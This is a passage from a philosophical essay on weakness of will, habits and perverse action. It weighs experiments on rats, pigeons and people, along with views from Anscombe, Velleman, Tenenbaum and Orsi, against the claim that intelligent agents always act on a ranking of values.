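The formula doesn't explain some lapses. In an experiment by the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues, a child can have one marshmallow at once or wait and get a second. Suppose the wait is 15 minutes and *k* is 0.05 per minute. At the start, two marshmallows later are worth 2/1.75, or about 1.14, which is more than 1, so the child waits. After ten minutes they are worth 2/1.25, or 1.6, so the child should be even more willing to wait. Yet children sometimes wait for a while and then eat the one marshmallow. Heinzelmann says that researchers have responded with more complex models, which allow for uncertainty or for visceral impulses. Allowing for uncertainty is reasonable, since a child might begin to doubt that the adult is coming back. But adding visceral impulses seems to assume what the formula was supposed to explain.

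If discounting explains the diner's behaviour, she acted on her values throughout. At each moment she chose whichever of dessert and sleep she valued more, so her case is consistent with the exclusive reading. It fits poorly with the endorsed reading, which requires one system of values, because a trader could exploit the reversal. Suppose the person in the table holds a promise of the 50. Ten days ahead, she would pay a unit to exchange it for a promise of the 100. On the day, she would pay another unit to change back, leaving her with the same 50 and two fewer units.

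However, economists infer the formula's *V* from what people choose, so it is an as-if value. A curve that fits someone's choices doesn't show that anything in her ranks rewards that way. The theory can't describe a diner who orders dessert against her own judgement because, as Heinzelmann points out, it treats choice, preference and value as matching by definition. Its success therefore can't be evidence that no such people exist.

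### Habits

Researchers who study learning distinguish two ways of choosing an action. *Model-based* control predicts the outcome of each action and works out how good that outcome would be now. *Model-free* control stores a single score for each action, summarising how well it has turned out before. Looking up a score takes much less work than planning, but the score can be out of date.

A simple rule for updating the score *q* after each attempt is

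new *q* = old *q* + η(*r* − old *q*),

where *r* is the reward just received and η sets how quickly the learner adjusts. Suppose that η is 0.2 and that a rat gets a food pellet worth 1 every time it presses a lever. Its score for pressing rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36 and 0.488, and after 20 presses it is about 0.99. If the pellets then make the rat sick somewhere else, the score stays at 0.99, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. Nothing in the number records that the reward was food.

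The psychologists Adams and Dickinson devised the *outcome-devaluation test* for this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for pellets. Away from the lever, researchers either let the rat eat its fill of pellets or make it feel sick after eating them. They then return it to the lever but deliver no pellets, so that it can't learn during the test that pressing now earns something it doesn't want. After moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want than for food they still want. After extensive training, they keep pressing even when they no longer want the food, which researchers call a *habit*.

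The same effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009 in 31 participants who pressed keys for snacks. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce it, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's study.

| Task | Amount of practice compared | How the outcome lost its importance | Did more practice make people less flexible? |
|---|---|---|---|
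| 74 people pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected the shocks to one wrist | No significant effect |
| 72 people pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earpiece | No consistent effect |
| 43 people pressed keys for pictures of coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Researchers announced that some coins now cost points | No significant effect |
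| 64 people pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | No significant effect |
| 51 people pressed keys for M&Ms and popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | No significant effect |

In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by only 2% for the other. They evidently understood what they were avoiding, and longer practice made no significant difference.

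These failures don't show that people lack habits. In all five experiments, people kept responding to some extent for outcomes they no longer needed or wanted, especially in the two snack studies. Three days of practice may also be too few, since de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new habits took 66 days on average to form. Tricomi's participants were also lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder for them to plan. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, a later study, used a phone game for training and did find that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In an exploratory analysis, it also found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour rather than with habit. Equating habits with model-free control, as is usually done, may therefore be a mistake, at least for people.

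De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema were more likely to eat stale popcorn there, but the habit didn't predict what they ate in a meeting room. The cinema probably didn't make stale popcorn taste better.

Whether any value drives such eating depends partly on what a habit is. On the older *stimulus–response* theory, reward strengthens a link between a situation and a movement but has no further role. Sitting in the cinema triggers the hand movement, without any ranking of eating above not eating. A model-free learner, by contrast, scores eating the popcorn higher than leaving it alone. The devaluation test can't distinguish these accounts, since both predict that the behaviour will continue after the food goes bad.

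Dayan and colleagues add that, in animals, habits and planning seem to serve the same goals and to differ only in the information they use. A habit would then resemble plain error, like the student's misreading of the clock, except that someone eating stale popcorn has the information the student lacks: she can tell that the popcorn is stale, and she keeps reaching for it anyway. A defender of the exclusive reading can count the stored score as one of her values, but then knowing what she wants would be a poor guide to what she will do.

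### Pigeons that peck away their food

In *Pavlovian* learning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, regardless of what it does. In *instrumental* learning, it learns what its own actions cause. Experimenters usually arrange for the two to work together, but Williams and Williams (1969) put them in conflict.

If a small disc, called a key, lights up shortly before grain arrives, pigeons begin to peck the key, even though the grain will come anyway. Williams and Williams built on this earlier finding by changing one rule, so that a peck at the lit key cancelled the grain on that trial. To be fed every time, a pigeon only had to leave the key alone. Dayan and colleagues report that the birds pecked less than before but kept pecking, and so lost food they could have had.

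In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams tested whether pigeons peck a key that cancels their food because they haven't noticed the rule. They gave each bird two kinds of trial. Pecking a red key cancelled the food, while pecking a white key made no difference, and the experimenters matched how often food followed each colour. The rule affected the birds' behaviour but didn't stop them from pecking. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), Schwartz and Williams found that the frequency of long pecks depended on whether they produced food, while that of short pecks did not. They proposed that the short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding.

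Other animals have similar problems. Hershberger put chicks in a "looking-glass" environment where they could reach food only by running away from it, and the chicks couldn't learn to do so. Keller and Marian Breland taught animals to drop an object down a chute in return for food. The animals did it at first, but later they became unable to let go of the object.

Dayan and colleagues built a model of the pigeons. Once a bird has had enough practice, its stored score is 1 for holding back and 0 for pecking, so its instrumental learning is entirely in favour of holding back. But the lit key predicts food, and the model adds an innate pull towards pecking that grows with the amount of food the bird has come to expect. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much this pull counts against the stored scores. If the bird holds back on a fraction *p* of trials, it gets food on that fraction, so the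 light is worth *p*. Its behaviour then settles where

*p* = σ(5[(1 − ω) − ω*p*]).

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the strength of a preference into a probability, and the 5 sets how reliably the bird follows its stronger preference.

| Weight of the innate pull (ω) | How often the bird holds back and gets food |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 2/3 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

At ω = 2/3 the two influences balance. The stored scores push the bird to hold back with a strength of 1/3, and the innate pull towards pecking is also 1/3 (2/3 × 1/2). The bird can't simply improve with practice, because the more often it holds back, the more often food follows the light, and the stronger its urge to peck becomes.

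Dayan and colleagues expect ω to be fairly high in nature, since approaching signs of food has usually been beneficial over evolution. They suggest that the will might work by lowering ω when approaching is harmful.

In the model, the pigeon is a better counterexample to the exclusive reading than the rat at its lever, because the rat at least has an old score in favour of pressing. The pigeon's scores are 1 for holding back and 0 for pecking, and it often pecks anyway. The value of being near a sign of food does contribute to the peck, since the bird wouldn't peck a light that predicted nothing, but no score favours pecking over holding back. One could reply that evolution ranked pecking higher, but that ranking would belong to a selection process and not to the bird, a distinction Ngo draws for insects and their societies.

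A pigeon is not generally intelligent, so its behaviour counts against the claim about general-purpose AI only if something similar happens in people. Dayan and colleagues propose that innate responses explain much of what looks like impatience in people. These responses are directed at whatever is within reach, so they make a person seem short-sighted even if her preferences haven't changed. Dayan and colleagues simulated an agent finding its way to food in a maze. When a light that it associated with food came on elsewhere, the agent veered towards the light, and as ω increased it did so from more of the maze. If they are right, a dieter might reach for a cream bun on the table without ever having judged it the better option.

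De Wit and colleagues describe experiments in which people could press a left key for popcorn or a right key for M&Ms. A picture they had learned to associate with popcorn biased them towards the left key, even when they no longer wanted popcorn. Without the picture, the same people adjusted their choices to what they now wanted. Unlike a habit, the bias did not need long training. A bias towards one of two keys is far less serious than ruining a diet, but it shows that a cue can push an intelligent adult towards something she no longer wants.

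### "Wanting" and liking

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) proposed that dopamine gives rewards *incentive salience*, which makes them attractive and hard to ignore. They reviewed the evidence and concluded that dopamine systems produce neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about that pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues call incentive salience "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from wanting in the everyday sense. According to a passage quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, "wanting" need not involve a conscious goal.

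Learned cues can acquire incentive salience too. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three signs of this: the cue attracts the animal, the animal will work to get the cue itself, and the cue makes the animal try harder for the reward. A cue's effect also depends on the state of the body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with the idea that a food cue produces intense motivation in a hungry animal but much less in one that has just eaten.

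Berridge and a different Robinson tested how far a change in the body could alter motivation in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). They put 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. One lever came with a sound and was followed by a squirt of water, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats quickly learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared.

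After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the researchers gave the rats injections that made their bodies crave salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, although that much salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed. Days later, once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

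A stored score can't explain this. After 50 nasty experiences, the score for the salt lever should have been well below zero, and it should have stayed there until the rat tasted salt again and found it pleasant. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the brain adjusts the learned value at the moment the animal meets the cue. Leaving out later rewards, it comes to

"wanting" = *r* + log κ,

where *r* is the learned value and κ reflects the present state of the body and brain. Suppose *r* is −2. In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the lever stays at −2 and the rat avoids it. If salt deficiency raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3, the total is +1, and the rat approaches.

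Deliberate planning doesn't seem to explain it either. In some earlier studies, rats newly short of salt did not take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it again while short of it. Robinson and Berridge think the difference is whether there is a distinctive cue for the craving to act on. This response to cues is useful outside the laboratory. Kenyan elephants that have eaten salty rock in a volcanic cave reportedly follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to find more.

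The salt experiment separates "wanting" from *learned* value. It doesn't show that "wanting" can occur without liking, though people often cite Berridge's work as proof of that. Towards the end of the lever's appearances, over 80% of the rats licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something nice. When the salty water came later that day, they mostly seemed to enjoy it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* also says that salt appetite increases both "wanting" and liking. The argument for "wanting" without liking rests more on the effects of drugs. According to Berridge and Terry Robinson, drugs can leave the brain oversensitive to cues for the drug, so that "wanting" grows even if pleasure doesn't.

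The salt-starved rats are a weaker counterexample to the exclusive reading than the pigeons, because salt really had become good for them and they lost interest in the lever when they no longer needed it. Nibbling a metal lever is a poor way to get salt, but their behaviour responded to the outcome in a way that a habit doesn't. Incentive salience looks more troubling for the exclusive reading when it grows on its own. A state that draws someone towards a thing she neither enjoys nor thinks good is a desire, so it satisfies the weak reading. But it is hard to say in what respect she ranks the thing highly, except that she is drawn to it.

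### Competing values or none

Haas takes the research to show that weak-willed people act on values after all. In the Brains Blog discussion, she proposes replacing the philosophical notion of desire with reward and value as learning researchers define them. On her account, the mind contains at least three partly independent decision systems. A hardwired system approaches good things and withdraws from bad ones, a habitual system uses stored scores, and a deliberative system compares possible courses of action.

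Each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its evaluation is. The system with the highest estimated accuracy takes control, even if another system has found a more valuable option. Haas uses this to explain why Davidson gets out of bed to brush his teeth. His deliberative system correctly ranks a good night's sleep higher, but his habitual system takes control because its past evaluations of brushing at bedtime have been very accurate.

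Haas explains Austin's second helping of ice cream differently. Early in his deliberation, the thought of the ice cream triggers the hardwired system, which cuts off the branch of the decision tree on which he abstains. He can still foresee the bad consequences of eating it, but he has no alternative left to consider, so he eats it calmly. This explains the "finesse" well. It is less clear that he is still akratic, since on this account he is no longer considering abstaining when he eats.

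If Haas is right, every lapse comes from some system's valuation, so the exclusive reading survives but the endorsed reading fails. Even so, estimated accuracy determines which system takes charge, not a valuation of outcomes. The hardwired system also may not fit Haas's account. In Dayan and colleagues' model, it assigns a value to the light, and the pecking follows automatically. Saying that the system *values pecking* adds a ranking of actions that the model doesn't contain.

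The philosopher Zina Ward objects that Haas's account covers too much. In her example, a woman sets off for a friend's birthday party and finds herself driving to work. Her habitual system has taken over from her deliberative one, but she is absent-minded, not weak-willed. The example is also awkward for the exclusive reading, because the woman steers skilfully through every junction towards a place she doesn't want to be. A defender could call this a slip, like the sneeze that turns on the light, but unlike a sneeze, her driving responds to her surroundings, such as red lights.

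Chandra Sripada, also in the Brains Blog discussion, thinks that explaining weakness of will requires a separate faculty of will as well as judgement and appetite. This faculty can restrain appetite but sometimes doesn't. Sripada identifies it with what psychologists call cognitive control, the ability to override habits and distractions. On one theory, the brain continually and unconsciously estimates whether exercising control is worth the effort. The student who could stop scrolling but doesn't would then be acting on an estimate that stopping isn't worth the effort. That estimate is a ranking, though she would probably reject it if she knew about it.

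According to the traditional *stimulus-driven* view, by contrast, many lapses involve no value. As Moors explains it, a stimulus can activate a response directly, without any representation of what the response will achieve. Planning is slow and demanding, so it can interrupt the response only when a person has enough time, energy and motivation. On this view, a smoker who wants to quit lights up because the sight of cigarettes triggers smoking and her concern for her health is too weak to stop it. Such common lapses would be counterexamples to the exclusive reading.

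Moors rejects this. She argues that goal-directed processes can also be automatic, so they can operate even when a person is busy. When they conflict with stimulus-driven processes, they should usually determine what the person does, because they are both automatic and better at getting people what they want. On her account, an apparent conflict between a goal and a reflex is usually a conflict between two goals. The smoker may, perhaps without realising it, want to relieve stress or assert her independence from people who tell her not to smoke.

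One objection is that smokers sincerely care more about their health than about pleasure. Moors replies that people also consider how likely an action is to achieve its goal. Suppose a smoker values health at 10 and the pleasure of a cigarette at 3. She is 90% sure that this cigarette will be pleasant, but thinks that skipping it has only a 1% chance of saving her health. Smoking then scores 2.7 and abstaining 0.1. Each cigarette is a sensible choice by this calculation, even though smoking for 20 years may give her cancer. But if she accepts this reasoning, she no longer thinks it would be better to skip this cigarette, so she is in the same position as Jimmy with his mousse. Moors accepts that, on her account, some apparently weak-willed behaviour is not weak-willed.

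Moors also argues that behaviour that survives devaluation may serve a different goal. People under stress who keep eating after they are full, for example, may be eating to relieve the stress, in which case researchers who conclude that the eating is a habit have devalued the wrong outcome. But if one can always suggest another goal, no behaviour will ever count as stimulus-driven, and the goals will be as-if values. Moors avoids this to some extent by pointing to studies that manipulate the other goals directly. Her explanation predicts that people will stop overeating when something else relieves their stress, which such studies can test.

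Her scepticism about human habits fits de Wit and colleagues' five failures, which she cites. It fits less well with the finding that a picture kept people pressing for popcorn they didn't want, and the pigeons' behaviour is even harder to explain as pursuit of some other goal. She allows that stimulus-driven behaviour occurs in exceptional cases, which are enough to count against a claim about what an intelligent agent *must* do.

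In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm consider what competing valuation systems would mean for giving a machine human values. They suggest that people choose inconsistently because several such systems influence their choices, and that we might endorse only one of them if we understood our brains better. Their candidate is the model-based system, which might contain something like a hidden utility function that behaviour never consistently expresses. Brain research alone couldn't confirm this idea, attractive as it is. A scan might show which system controlled the dieter's choice to eat the cake, but deciding that the other system holds her true values requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. People can also plan against their better judgement. Jenny, the injured athlete, plans her training meticulously even though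 she thinks she should retire.

Changing the student's circumstances could help show why she reaches for her phone. If her preferences reverse with time, she might happily give the phone to her flatmate at dinner and want it back at eleven. If she is calming her nerves, as Moors might suspect, she should lose interest once the exam is over. If she still unlocks the phone every time it glows, even when the exam is over, she is relaxed, and she knows it is only a low-battery warning, she is behaving much like the pigeons.

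## Perverse and pointless action

People can usually say what appealed to them about an action, even one they regret. Sam liked the wine, and the student thought the videos were funny. Many philosophers go further and believe that whenever someone acts intentionally, she takes what she is doing to be good. They call this thesis the *guise of the good*.

Plato's Socrates defended an extreme version of the guise of the good, on which nobody ever errs willingly. Kirwin (2023) explains in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* that most later defenders claim only that the agent must see *some* good in what she does, even if she admits that the reasons against it are overwhelmingly stronger. Akrasia doesn't threaten this weaker version. Raz, in *The Guise of the Bad*, describes the akratic person as acting for a reason he considers defeated but still thinks shows some merit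 in the action, as Sam could say of drinking his wine.

Defenders of the exclusive reading need to distinguish ranking an outcome from merely being pulled towards it. The weaker version lets them do this, since they can say that an agent must see at least some good in whatever it ranks highly. But then perverse action threatens the exclusive reading more than akrasia does. Someone who does a thing *because* it is bad, or who sees nothing good in it, seems to be acting on no positive value.

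Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Imp of the Perverse" (1845) describes such a motive. Its narrator thinks people have a primitive impulse to act "for the reason that we should not". His examples are that people put off an urgent task although they know delay will be ruinous, and edge towards a precipice because reason tells them to step back. He has got away with murder and inherited his victim's estate. Years later it strikes him that he is safe as long as he isn't foolish enough to confess, and soon he runs through the streets and confesses. The story is a weak counterexample, partly because it is fiction and partly because the narrator insists that he couldn't help himself, which makes his confession look more like compulsion than perversity.

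### The question "Why?"

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, illustrates where the questioning stops. If a man pumping water says he wants the water to go a mile further south, we would ask why he wants that. If he says it will reach children who have no clean water, we don't need to ask further. He has given what Anscombe called a *desirability characterisation*, which shows the good he sees in what he is doing.

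Some answers to the question "Why did you do that?" fail to make an action intelligible. Anscombe imagined someone who just wants a saucer of mud, and someone who hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. When asked why, the second man says "for no particular reason". That answer would make sense from someone doodling on an envelope, but Anscombe found it unintelligible as an explanation of the books.

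The examples show persuasively that we wouldn't understand the man, but they don't show that he couldn't exist. He might also have a motive he can't name. Boswell discusses "Freudian Dave", who kneels because of unconscious beliefs and drives but has no answer when asked why. Dave easily satisfies the weak reading, but it is much harder to tell whether anything in him ranks kneeling as better than standing.

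### Stealing because it is wrong

In the *Confessions*, Augustine recalls stripping a pear tree near his family's vineyard one night with some other boys. The pears weren't tempting to look at or taste. The boys barely tried them before throwing them to the hogs, and Augustine writes that they enjoyed the theft only because it was forbidden.

Orsi's *Perverse Reasons* (2021) uses the story to define a kind of perversity. A person acts for a *normatively perverse* reason when an evaluative thought moves him to do something that the same thought, if true, counts against. Augustine stole because stealing is wrong, and its wrongness is a reason not to steal. The definition excludes most villains. Orsi's Mr Sadik spreads unfounded scary news because it will cause people pain, but he never considers whether causing pain is bad. He pursues a nasty goal much as the paperclip maximizer pursues an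 odd one. Perversity is *pure* if badness is the only attraction, and *unconflicted* if the badness doesn't also put the person off.

Orsi takes the theft to be pure and unconflicted, as far as one can see, but the *Confessions* gives some grounds for doubt. Augustine adds that he would not have done it alone, and he wonders whether he was enjoying a sham freedom by breaking a law with impunity. Company and freedom are both good things to want. Anscombe gave a similar explanation of Satan's cry "Evil be thou my Good" in *Paradise Lost*. If asked what is good about evil, Satan might answer that it leaves his will free and unsubmissive. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that this produces "a rather sappy Satan", who wants evil only for the sake of liberty and so is still pursuing the good.

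Tenenbaum adds that Satan can't be attracted to badness as such, since foul-tasting food and badly played music don't appeal to him. This shows that Satan is drawn to only some bad things, but it doesn't identify anything good in the things he wants. Someone who loves danger on a mountain may hate it on a motorway, yet danger may still be what draws her to the mountain.

According to Orsi, a perverse person need not be confused, either. Augustine can accept that there is a strong reason against stealing but deny that it is a reason *for him*. He can then treat the wrongness as his own reason to steal without contradicting himself, and he needn't feel the inner struggle of someone acting against his better judgement. Orsi thinks the fault lies in how Augustine relates to other people. When the owner of the pears objects that theft is wrong, Augustine's answer amounts to "so what?", and the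 only justification he could honestly offer is that the theft was wrong. He treats the owner as someone to whom he owes no reasonable justification.

If Orsi is right, neither rationality nor a good grasp of right and wrong prevents a person from being perverse. But this coherent Augustine is a poor counterexample to the exclusive reading, because he ranks stealing the pears above leaving them alone, and an observer who knew his ranking could predict what he would do. He may even endorse the ranking. A better counterexample is someone who is drawn to an act by its wrongness without judging that wrongness is a reason in its favour. Orsi's account allows for such people, although he assumes rather than argues that perverse agency is possible.

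### Whether wanting something means thinking it good

Velleman's main argument, which doesn't depend on Satan, starts from the difference in fit that Smith relied on. People treat what they desire as something to bring about, and what they believe as true. Defenders of the guise of the good infer that a desire is a kind of value judgement. But someone who imagines that it is raining also treats it as true that it is raining, without judging that it is. A belief is a judgement because people regulate their beliefs to get the truth right, for instance by giving them up when the evidence changes. By the same reasoning, a desire would be a value judgement only if people regulated their desires to get right what is worth bringing about.

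Velleman thinks that desire tracks only what is attainable, since people can wish for something that seems impossible but can't desire it. He finds no comparable sign that desire tracks the good, and perverse desires suggest that it doesn't. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because anyone who understands it can see that it is false. Yet people in a playful mood can want things that they think have no particular value, and people in a self-destructive mood can want things that they think will harm them. Velleman takes the general point from Michael Stocker, who complained in "Desiring the Bad" (1979) that philosophers overwhelmingly assume that "the good and only the good attracts".

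Velleman also imagines that a profound disappointment has left him in despair. He stays at home with the shades drawn, curses the day he was born and smashes some crockery. He isn't trying to feel better, a project that seems to him as ludicrous as any other. If smashing things seemed good to him in any way, even good for someone in despair, he would make a point of not doing it.

Ironing shirts would seem as worthless to Velleman's despairing man as smashing things, so his choice to smash things needs explaining. Velleman would presumably answer that smashing things *makes sense* in the light of despair, and he thinks that anyone who acts for reasons has to care about doing what makes sense. But then the man does rank smashing above ironing, though by a standard other than goodness. The example therefore counts more against the guise of the good than against the exclusive reading. Velleman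 later proposed that everyone who acts aims at self-understanding or intelligibility. Tenenbaum doubts this standard too, and asks why a person shouldn't give up a little self-understanding for a lot of money.

Tenenbaum's own defence separates two versions of the guise of the good. On the *content version*, which Raz holds, someone who acts intentionally believes that there is some good in the action. This version is hard to extend to desire because, as Velleman points out, young children want things long before they have any concept of what is worth wanting. On the *attitude version*, which requires no such belief, intending an action is itself a way of holding it good, just as believing something is a way of holding it true. Desiring something consists in its appearing good. This appearance can persist in someone who knows better, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who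 knows it is straight. Gary Watson described a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. On the attitude version, hitting the opponent appears good to the player even if he knows there is nothing good about it.

In *The Guise of the Guise of the Bad* (2018), Tenenbaum extends the account to perverse action by comparing it with perverse belief. If the player does hit his opponent, he is like someone who forms a belief on evidence she knows to be worthless.

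Kieran Setiya objects that the thesis is superfluous. A person can know what she is doing and why, know that her reason is a bad one, and still act intentionally. Tenenbaum answers that even if others can judge her reason to be bad, it doesn't follow that she can judge it so herself while acting on it. Similarly, I can say that you believe something on poor evidence, but I can't normally form a belief on evidence I consider inadequate. But the comparison helps only if acting resembles believing in this respect, and Velleman's argument about perverse desire was meant to show that wanting doesn't.

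It is also unclear how to detect an appearance of goodness. We know that a stick in water looks bent to people because they say so, even while they bet that it is straight. If the only evidence that smashing crockery appears good to Velleman is that he smashes it, no behaviour could count against the attitude version, for the same reason that a utility function can be found to fit any agent.

### Radios and refrigerators

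A feeling might be one independent sign. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, argue that desires give us reasons because they dispose us to feel attracted to what we desire. They begin with Quinn's example of a man disposed to turn on every radio. Quinn thought that this disposition might help explain why the man turned on a particular radio, but that it gave him no reason to do so.

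Smithies and Weiss agree that Quinn's man has no reason to turn on radios, because they think someone has a reason only if he could rationally conclude on reflection that he has one. Quinn's man feels no attraction to turning radios on, and he can learn about his disposition only by watching what he does, as the module in Alexander's robot had to. When he reflects, he finds nothing in favour of turning on another radio. Smithies and Weiss think that the man in Davidson's example, who feels a yen to drink a can of paint, does have some reason to drink it, though he has a much stronger reason not to.

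They also deny that Quinn's man has a desire to turn on radios. May disagrees, but partly because May uses "desire" in a broad sense, in which the man can have a desire that gives him no reason to act.

It is less clear whether he ranks anything. Smithies and Weiss stipulate that he will enter a room if he thinks there are radios in it, but not if he thinks they are wired to explosives. So he takes steps to turn radios on, and in effect ranks turning them on above leaving them off but below staying alive. He is a counterexample to the exclusive reading if ranking something highly requires seeing or feeling some good in it. If consistent trade-offs are enough, he does act on a ranking, but then almost anything that steers intelligent behaviour would count as a value.

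The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse drew attention to more familiar cases, which she called *arational actions*. People jump up and down for joy, cover their faces in the dark out of shame, and gouge holes in a photograph of someone they hate. As Scarantino and Nielsen (2015) set them out in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, her conditions are:

1. The action is intentional.
2. The agent doesn't do it for a reason, in the sense of wanting some end and believing that the action is a means to it.
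3. The agent would not have done it without being in the grip of an emotion.

Suppose that Jane hates Joan and gouges out the eyes in a photograph of Joan. She doesn't believe that this will hurt Joan. Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, gives the example of someone kicking a broken refrigerator. She wants it to work, but it would be absurd to suppose that she expects the kick to fix it.

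Someone who kicks a thing in anger may want to express the anger or expect to enjoy the kick. Hursthouse rejected both explanations, and people do often kick things with neither in mind. Michael Smith replied that Jane, who gouges out the eyes in a photograph of Joan, wants to do this and believes she can do it by doing what she is doing. The same kind of reply could be given for any action, and Smith himself called it "distinctly unsatisfying" unless one adds the emotion that produced the desire. Peter Goldie suggested that Jane wants to scratch out Joan's real eyes, knows that she mustn't, and imagines doing it. But as Scarantino and Nielsen point out, she could imagine it and leave the photograph alone. Goldie also conceded that his account doesn't cover someone who kicks a table, since the table needn't stand for anything.

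Scarantino and Nielsen think some of these actions are ordinary means to an emotion's goal, while others are *displaced*, like the behaviour of animals whose motives are blocked or in conflict. Jane would presumably stop if she noticed the photograph was of somebody else, so her action still depends on what it achieves. The kick is a better counterexample to the exclusive reading, because the person kicks even though she knows it achieves nothing she wants. Tenenbaum could reply that she sees something good in the kick itself, just as he thinks a jealous lover might see good in breaking a picture but none in a broken picture.

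### Shocks, pens and high places

Psychologists have watched people do unpleasant things to themselves for no obvious reason. In the best-known experiment, by Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014), 55 undergraduates first felt a mild electric shock, and 76% of them said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Each then spent 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think or press a button that would repeat the shock. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) report in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* that 25 of the students (45%) pressed it, including 71% of the men and 26% of the women. Most pressed it once or twice, but one person pressed it 190 times.

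Wilson and colleagues thought that people found it so hard to entertain themselves by thinking that a shock came as a relief. Fox and colleagues objected in *Is thinking really aversive?* that 57% of participants never shocked themselves and just 17% shocked themselves more than twice. Nearly everyone therefore spent nearly all of the 15 minutes thinking. The 57% figure apparently covers only the 42 participants who would have paid to avoid the shock. In *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and that the results had surprised them.

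Eder and colleagues tested the explanation by offering a choice of shocks. They adjusted the current until each of 70 people found it slightly painful, then raised it by 30%. One button gave this familiar shock, and three others gave a weaker shock, a stronger one and one of random strength. People who only wanted to escape thinking should have preferred the weaker shock, thrill-seekers the stronger or random one, and people curious about uncertain shocks the random one.

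Of the 70 participants, 62 shocked themselves, and most of them tried every button. The median was three presses each for the weaker and familiar shocks and two each for the others, so none of the predictions was very accurate. People who were more bored tended to press more (a correlation of 0.31), but so did people who found the time more exciting (0.30). On average, participants rated the 15 minutes as slightly pleasant. Across four experiments with 254 people, many still gave themselves painful shocks when a harmless option was available, or when the researchers had helped them think pleasant thoughts.

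Eder and colleagues conclude that many people were curious about the shocks and how they would react to them. Curiosity explains why someone would try each button, but it explains less well why people returned to the familiar one, since they already knew what it felt like. Boredom may account for some of those presses.

Hsee and Ruan (2016) studied curiosity more directly, using prank pens that could shock people who clicked them. As Eder and colleagues describe the study, people passing the time most often clicked pens that might shock them, and much less often clicked pens that were certain to. People ordinarily value finding out what will happen and relieving boredom, so most of these people were probably acting on something they valued. Curiosity less easily explains why someone would click a pen she knows will hurt her, although she may be testing how much she can stand.

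Researchers have also surveyed people about the urge Poe described at the precipice. *The High Place Phenomenon* summarises the first survey, by Hames and colleagues (2012), in which half of the people who had never considered suicide, and over three quarters of those who had, had at some time felt something like an urge to jump from a high place. Teismann and colleagues, in *High place phenomenon*, found the experience in about 45% of Germans who had never considered suicide, and thought it unlikely to reflect a hidden death wish.

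Hames and colleagues suggested that people who report an urge to jump from a high place have misread a safety signal. Someone near an edge steps back before thinking, then notices that she was in no danger of falling and concludes that she must have wanted to jump. If this is right, she never had the urge. The explanation predicts that the experience will be more common among people who are easily alarmed by their own signs of anxiety, and Teismann and colleagues did find that link. But *High place phenomenon, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and suicidality* reported that, in two samples, obsessive-compulsive symptoms predicted the experience and sensitivity to anxiety did not. That result fits an unwanted, intrusive thought at least as well as a misread signal. Under either explanation, the surveys measured urges, and an urge that nobody acts on can't refute a claim about action.

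### Naming the value in advance

With enough ingenuity, one can find something good in almost any action. Describing the action in terms of that good is useful if the description also implies that the person would behave differently in some other situation.

| What someone did | What he or she might have valued | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Augustine stole pears | The company and excitement of a raid | He turns down an equally exciting prank because there is nothing wrong with it |
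| A student shocked herself | Finding out how it felt | She keeps pressing long after she knows |
| Jane attacked a photograph | Harming Joan, if only in pretence | She is just as happy to attack a stranger's photograph |
| Someone kicked a refrigerator | Letting off anger | She kicks it even though she has found that kicking things makes her angrier |
| Velleman smashed crockery | Relief | He carries on after finding that it brings none |

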